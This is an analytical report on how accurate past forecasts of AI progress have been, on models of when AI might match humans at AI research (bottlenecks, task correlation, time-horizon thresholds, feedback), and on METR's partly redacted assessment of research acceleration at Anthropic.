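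On FrontierMath, reasoning from difficulty erred in the other direction, producing a forecast that was too high. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and thought 75% reasonable, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But these levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it could not. The jump from o3 was also misleading. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 was announced, and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

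Respondents' forecasts were less accurate on the survey's other questions. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for an increase from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI made all three changes, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. Many respondents doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with little training in biology.

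Many respondents extrapolated too little revenue growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the starting value corrected to $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores do not show whose date for human-level AI is right, because people who disagree about the date can agree about next year's scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But the respondents who expected it later did just as well on the benchmarks, and even slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 round closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion up to the end of the year, so nobody can score it fully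 yet.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts disagreed widely. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

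The panel's clearest result so far is in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Because the question included substantial assistance, there is little doubt that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts. Todd, a panel member who thought himself more optimistic than most, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

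The panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did, although AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. The score did reach 40% by then, and it rose to 94% in September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Panellists disagreed, however, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

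On 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

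With 255 days left in the year, the experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original rate. The faster rate from METR's January update would have given a year-end horizon of 5.8 hours. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, the horizon would reach eight hours in about ten months even at the old rate. The experts were not simply extending the trend, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown or to distrust METR's 80% figures.

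### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra was a careful forecaster who had placed third in the AI Digest survey, but she still misjudged the time horizon. On 14 January 2026, she extended the 2019–2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon, which gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. She could not tell whether the faster recent growth would last, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

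METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind, although she did not take the number literally. She was more impressed that, of the 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. On 5 March, she wrote that it no longer seemed likely that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the length of task at which they would fail half the time was more than 100 hours.

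She also suspected that the measure would stop making sense for tasks that long. Few software projects are a single month-long task in the way that fixing a bug is a single one-hour task. Most consist of shorter tasks that a team can divide up, so agents able to do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She thought this would probably not work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

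GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, which is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast. Her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 (about three quarters of a doubling), and her March guess is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5 (1.3 doublings). Neither error is final, because the year is not over, newer models may do better, and METR has changed its tasks. But the evidence that made her January forecast look far too low after seven weeks seems to have led her to overcorrect.

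Her forecast for overall ability has been more accurate. In January, she expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Steady growth at that rate would have brought it to about 163 by early August, when the actual best was 162.5.

Her ten forecasts about named tasks had mixed results. The table gives Cotra's assessment on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (about 80% likely in 2026) | Harder task (about 20% likely in 2026) |
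|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not yet, but on track | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet, but possible |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
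| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But she had given the journal paper and the wedding the same 20% chance, and seven months later AI had arguably reached the first milestone and was nowhere near the second. Adjusting for faster progress would have raised both forecasts, not just the one for the paper.

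Cotra's probabilities could still prove well calibrated. If five independent tasks each have a 20% chance of success, about one should succeed. By August roughly one had, which fits the weak form of the claim. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had considered a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 plausible, because companies were using much more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, but he thought this might reflect a one-time jump from o3. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25%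 to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

That correction also went too far. In a later post for Redwood Research, he explained that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, but that he had treated this as ordinary variation until Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved its dates earlier that spring.

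Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, telling the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work unsupervised on tasks lasting weeks. In August, co-founder Jack Clark still considered the prediction on track, according to *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. To make the prediction testable, he inferred that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction would be clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Working backwards from March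 2027, he also inferred that if the prediction was right, AI should succeed at most two-week engineering tasks inside an AI company by June 2026, and at most tasks lasting many months by September.

Progress is well behind that schedule. Greenblatt assumed that horizons on internal tasks would be about half of METR's, so two-week internal tasks correspond to a METR horizon of about 160 hours, four times GPT-6 Astra's in November. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks. The prediction's date has not passed, but it can now come true only if progress speeds up very abruptly. One part has already come true, since Anthropic's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does routinely. Progress would therefore seem ahead of schedule if judged only by mathematics, but behind if judged by long engineering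 projects.

The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated the overall pace of progress, though by less. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Progress varied widely between measures. They had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast.

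Other company leaders also made predictions that were too early. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three predictions for 2025 that did not come true: Elon Musk predicted that chatbots would become smarter than humans, Sam Altman that fully autonomous AI would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of all code. Todd suggests that what leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. This rule adjusts their timelines but doesn't identify which of their predictions will come true first.

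### Simple trends and expert judgment

The 50% time horizon for the end of 2026 is the best case for comparing trend extension with judgment, because several people recorded forecasts of it.

| Forecast or measurement | Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | METR's long-run trend | 16 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 2019–2025 trend | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend adjusted by judgment | 24 hours |
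| METR's rate published in January 2026 | One doubling every 4.3 months | 41 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Judgment after Opus 4.6 | Over 100 hours |
| METR's November update | Measurement for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

Extending the recent trend gave the most accurate forecast, but extending the long-run trend was less accurate than Cotra's January judgment. A forecaster has to decide which period's trend to extend, and in January nobody could know that the faster rate would continue. Todd says many of his early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress because he chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

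In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 resolved questions, including ones about nuclear weapons and climate. The algorithms benefited from rare events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly, so the result does not apply directly to AI benchmarks, where a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

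Evidence from AI questions alone is less one-sided. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, reported that its users' combined forecasts on AI clearly beat naive baselines. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that his own forecasts were most accurate where he knew the field or could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was "hot". His overall Brier score was 0.22.

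Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI well did so largely by expecting straight lines on logarithmic charts to continue. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical forecasts held up much better than its political and cultural ones. Some of the technical forecasts were about kinds of ability. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. Because he predicted the order in which new kinds of system would appear, his scenario is evidence against a very broad version of the weak form, but it would not have helped anyone choose between the wedding and the journal paper.

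### How few named tasks have been tested

Only a small part of this record is about named tasks. Three of the four AI results from the 2022 tournament are benchmark scores, and the fourth, the Olympiad medal, is a single achievement. None of AI Digest's 11 questions for 2025 was about whether AI would do a particular task. Apart from the 2016 survey, the clearest cases are the Olympiad medal, the Millennium Prize Problem, and Cotra's Pokémon and Olympiad tasks. Three of these four are in mathematics, where AI has improved unusually fast.

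It can be hard to tell whether AI has succeeded at a task, even when the question looks simple. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, Cowen seemed to be right. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that several systems had probably caught up on its benchmark of real-world questions. But Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark used a frozen set of human forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. It also thinks the questions differ from those decision-makers ask.

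Scoring forecasts of dates early introduces another bias, because early successes can be scored long before late ones. Suppose researchers say that each of ten tasks will take 20 years, and half of them will take longer. After three years, the only tasks with a result are those that AI mastered much sooner than expected, so the researchers appear to have underestimated AI every time. This bias probably exaggerates the errors in the AI Impacts surveys, though it cannot explain why a Millennium Prize Problem was solved before so many tasks with earlier forecast dates. Questions with a fixed deadline avoid the problem. Cotra's ten tasks have a deadline of 31 December 2026, when a failure to organise a wedding will count as much as a success in mathematics.

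## How uncertainty about single tasks affects the date of AI research parity

Forecasting a date for AI research parity means forecasting many tasks at once, because AI working alone would have to do every kind of work that research needs. An error about one essential task can matter more than accurate forecasts for all the others.

### The slowest part

AI research involves choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running and monitoring experiments, interpreting the results and communicating them. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. It expects that as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

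Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, shows how large this effect can be. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then, as *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) explains, the maximum overall speedup is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code. Making the coding ten times faster would make research 1.56 times faster, and making it instant would raise that to only 1.67. Even if AI did 99% of the work instantly, research would be at most 100 times faster.

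The law describes people working with AI, but parity also requires AI to do the remaining work itself. In her Planned Obsolescence post on milestones, Cotra says AI agents clearly make AI companies more productive. But if they replaced all the human staff, she thinks they would probably get badly stuck, and progress would stop within weeks.

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applied the slowest-part argument to the AI Futures Project's scenario. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* replies that the scenario's milestones already account for bottlenecks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to outperform people at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the work. If so, Amdahl's law is a weak objection to fast progress after the milestone but a good reason to expect the milestone itself to come late.

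Nobody knows which part of AI research will be slowest to automate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would constrain progress.

### Five parts with even odds

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) suggests that AI systems may not need to write memos if they can share information in other ways. Setting aside the communication of results leaves five parts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50% chance of mastering each part by a given year and that parity requires all five.

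If the parts are independent, the chance that AI masters all five by then is 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 32. If they always arrive together, it is 1 in 2, even though the forecasts for the individual parts are the same. The following table shows some intermediate cases, assuming the arrival dates are normally distributed and equally correlated with one another.

| Correlation between the parts' dates | Chance that AI masters all five |
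|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 1 | 50% |

A general ability factor would produce this correlation, because if all five parts depend on the same underlying ability, unexpectedly fast progress in that ability will bring them all forward. The factor that explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks implies a typical correlation of about 0.75 between two of them, which corresponds to a 27% chance in the table. However, a forecast of parity depends on the correlation between the dates when AI will master different kinds of research work, which could be much lower than the correlation between different models' scores on existing tests.

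The correlation also affects the expected date. Suppose a forecaster expects each of the five parts to take six years, with a standard deviation of three years. The last part would take about 9.5 years on average if the dates are independent, 7.7 years if their correlation is 0.75, and six years if all five arrive together. A forecaster who used six years as the estimate for parity could therefore be more than three years too early, even if the estimates for every part were right.

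Dividing research into more tasks lowers the estimated chance that AI masters all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* tasks, or less than 2% for the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list. The list also splits any task whose components AI might automate at very different times, which tends to lower the correlation. But AI could reach parity without mastering every task on the list.

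### Making up for weak parts

A constant-elasticity production function describes how far strength in some parts can make up for weakness in others. Let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of human research time that part *i* takes, and let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be the speed at which the available AI workforce could do that part, compared with the human staff. If each workforce divides its effort in the best way, the production function in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies that the pace of AI alone, relative to people alone, is

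(Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>σ−1</sup>)<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, not the logistic function of earlier formulas. When σ is 0, research needs all the parts in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily extra output from one part can replace output from another. When σ is 1, the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean. AI reaches parity when the result exceeds 1.

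The next table shows an invented example in which research has five parts, each taking 20% of people's time. AI is ten times as fast as people at four of them, and its speed at the fifth varies. The entries give the pace of AI alone as a multiple of the pace of people alone.

| AI's speed at the fifth part | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
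| One tenth of people's | 0.48 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| One hundredth of people's | 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Cannot do it at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

AI can therefore reach parity while still much worse than people at one part. With no substitution, it needs about 22% of people's speed at the fifth part, and only about 4% with σ = 0.61. The 1-in-32 figure is too pessimistic if "mastery" means matching people at everything. But if σ is 1 or less, being extremely good at four parts cannot make up for being unable to do the fifth.

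The paper uses a baseline of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and a range from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the wider economy, so they are only a rough guide to AI research. There is some reason to expect substitution between research tasks, though. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow coding and slow experiments.

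The elasticity also strongly affects how much AI can speed up the research of people working with it. If AI does half of the tasks and the supply of AI labour is unlimited, research can become at most twice as fast with σ = 0, but 5.9 times as fast with σ = 0.61. If it does 90% of the tasks, the limits are 10 and about 370 times. However, the model assumes that some tasks always remain human-only, so AI alone would make no progress and would never reach parity, even if it made people's research hundreds of times faster.

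### Computing power for AI workers and experiments

Extra computing power can run more copies of an AI system. If the copies can work in parallel, doubling their number would double every *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, and so the pace of AI alone. In the table, an AI workforce that does the fifth part at a hundredth of people's speed would need about three times as many copies to reach parity with σ = 0.61, or 20 times as many with σ = 0.

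An increase of that size is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, one leading company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. This assumes that running costs stay similar to today's. But extra copies do not help when AI fails at the same obstacle on every attempt, and such failures are common in METR's results.

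Research also needs computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily labour can replace it, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing, the two are good substitutes.

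Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour can replace computing fairly easily. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments close to the size of the best models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had little data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their results leave open whether computing would be a severe bottleneck.

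A shortage of computing for experiments probably affects what happens after parity more than whether AI has reached it, because people working alone would face the same shortage. The comparison is not quite equal, since AI researchers run on chips the company could otherwise use for experiments. The shortage could also delay parity by slowing the research that leads to it.

### An uncertain threshold

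Many forecasts use a single threshold, the time horizon at which AI could automate the work, instead of a list of the work's parts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, with several adjustments, to a horizon that its developers describe as a guess.

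If the required horizon is *k* times longer than expected, parity arrives log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) doubling times later. Suppose parity requires a horizon between one working month (167 hours) and one working year (about 2,000 hours). These differ by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which changes the date by about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and by about 25 months if it doubles every seven months.

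A gap between benchmarks and real work has a similar effect. A 33-fold gap like the one Naam calculated is about five doublings, so it adds 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. The following table combines the two uncertainties, starting from a benchmark horizon of 40 hours, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Gap on real work | Doubling time on real work | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
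|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 7.4 | 20.3 |
| None | 7 months | 14.4 | 39.5 |
| 33-fold | 3.6 months | 25.6 | 38.5 |
| 33-fold | 7 months | 49.7 | 74.8 |

A fixed gap adds the same delay whatever the threshold, whereas a slower growth rate adds time to every doubling. For a one-month horizon with no gap, the slower rate adds only seven months, compared with 18 months from a 33-fold gap. But the slower rate adds more delay than the gap once the threshold is more than about 5.3 doublings away. With a 33-fold gap, a one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away, so the slower rate adds 36 months, twice the delay from the gap.

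If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every seven, the gap between them would also widen, from 33-fold to about 100-fold in a year. A forecast that treated the gap as fixed would become less accurate over time.

The growth rate may not stay constant either. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, 10.7 doublings take 38 months. Starting from the same doubling time, they take about 24 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and about 64 months if each takes 10% more. AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier eventually, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

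According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the parameter for how the difficulty of doubling the time horizon changes could alone move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049 in AI Futures Project's model. METR's simpler model therefore leaves out time horizons and links the share of research that is automated directly to computing power and software efficiency.

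*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* keeps the time horizon but replaces the single threshold with gradual automation. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it, then uses the spread of task lengths to calculate how much work remains for humans. In its baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Cutting this work by 99% then takes about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. At the lowest value in the paper's range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the same cut takes 46 months.

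The calculation helps show how much the parity date depends on the spread of task lengths, but the paper estimates that spread from 96 of METR's tasks, which may not resemble the work of an AI company. The calculation also assumes that only a task's length determines whether AI can do it. If a short but essential task requires judgment that AI lacks, a longer time horizon won't mean that AI can do it.

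### Feedback from partial automation

AI can speed up AI research before it reaches parity. If it makes researchers more productive, the next models arrive sooner, and those models may automate more of the work. An extrapolation that ignores this feedback could give too late a date for parity.

How much AI speeds up research depends on which tasks it automates first. In the Amdahl example, automating all the coding would raise the output of the same staff by up to 67%. If communicating takes 5% of their time, automating all of it would raise output by only about 5%. Two sets of models with the same average ability could therefore have very different effects on the rate of progress.

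When labour becomes more productive, research output rises by a smaller proportion, because research also depends on computing power. METR assumes that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research by January 2026, which would make researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Under its assumptions about how much labour contributes, doubling effective labour raises research output by only about 7% to 27%.

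Feedback can bring parity forward even if it is too weak to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9%. At that level, AI still speeds up research, but not enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. They also report that the effect has recently been getting stronger.

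*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to do more research with each unit of computing power. This is because automating more tasks spreads the same computing power over more work. In the paper's simulations, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The paper does not treat 49% as a probability, because its inputs are too uncertain, but the result suggests that time horizons alone are not enough to judge the strength of feedback.

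Feedback also makes the parts of research less independent. If AI masters coding early, it can help researchers develop better methods for the other parts, which moves all their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's model, for example, automated coding speeds up research, which then improves AI's research taste. But further improvements in coding help less and less as computing power for experiments runs short. How soon a Superhuman AI Researcher follows the Automated Coder therefore depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when it masters coding.

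Adding these effects to the existing trend could overstate future progress. If AI assistance already contributed to the faster growth of 2025 and 2026, adding its full speedup to that rate would count part of it twice. Growth in computing power and staff also drove the past trend, and AI Futures Project warns that both could slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. Feedback from AI assistance would then have to offset that slowdown before progress could be faster than the old trend.

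Some delays may also be hard to shorten. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, almost as long as the fastest estimate of the time horizon's doubling time. If each doubling needed a new run of that length, even unlimited research labour could shorten the doubling time only slightly. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding more efficient training methods, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

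## Current forecasts of AI research parity

Several forecasters brought forward their dates for AI research parity in November 2026, largely because of one study. METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project used this estimate to calculate dates for its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, most of them in 2027.

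### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

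The headline estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It is the ratio of the current rate of improvement to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

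When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its own scores could be the better guide. Epoch AI's public index fits the lower ratio, since the best released models improved only slightly faster in the ten months after October 2025 than in the year before. But the index leaves out unreleased models, which Anthropic's researchers use every day.

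METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

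That last finding matters a great deal for parity, which depends on how fast AI makes progress working alone. At a company where AI has doubled the rate of progress, AI working alone could still make almost no progress.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

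Outsiders can therefore argue about the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% figure on trust. They also have to trust METR's finding, which Lorica considers significant, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Publishing everything might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

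*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the unpublished version.

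Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as a threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under the policy, though it would hardly matter to a forecaster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

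### A single jump or a faster trend

One large jump can raise the average rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and a new kind of model adds 8 points at once. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual gain, then 15 points the year after. A forecaster who expected another 23-point gain would overestimate by 8 points, or more than six months of normal progress.

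The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos, the family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped at Mythos but its rate did not otherwise change. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue the faster trend.

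A mixture of the two explanations is harder to rule out. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay started the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model.

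The choice makes only a modest difference to a forecast of next year's scores. METR's trend is about 29 AECI points a year, up from about 15, while a ratio of 1.63 would give about 25. The jump matters more for deciding what caused the acceleration. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. If much of the year's progress came from that one advance, AI contributed less over the year as a whole than the average suggests.

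dprkay also considers hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned as a major factor, and the possibility that the apparent acceleration is noise. But dprkay's own favoured explanation is not very reassuring for anyone who expects a slowdown. It is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate, which would mean that it is still accelerating.

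### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra explains why doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra puts the required labour uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work) at 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

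The first two steps imply a simple formula. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress and labour uplift is *u*, the new pace relative to the old one is

1 + *s*(√*u* − 1)

Cotra's figures of 2.5 and 3 correspond to shares of two thirds and one half. The table shows what different uplifts would do before ideas become harder to find.

| Labour uplift | Pace if algorithms supply half of normal progress | Pace if they supply two thirds |
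|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

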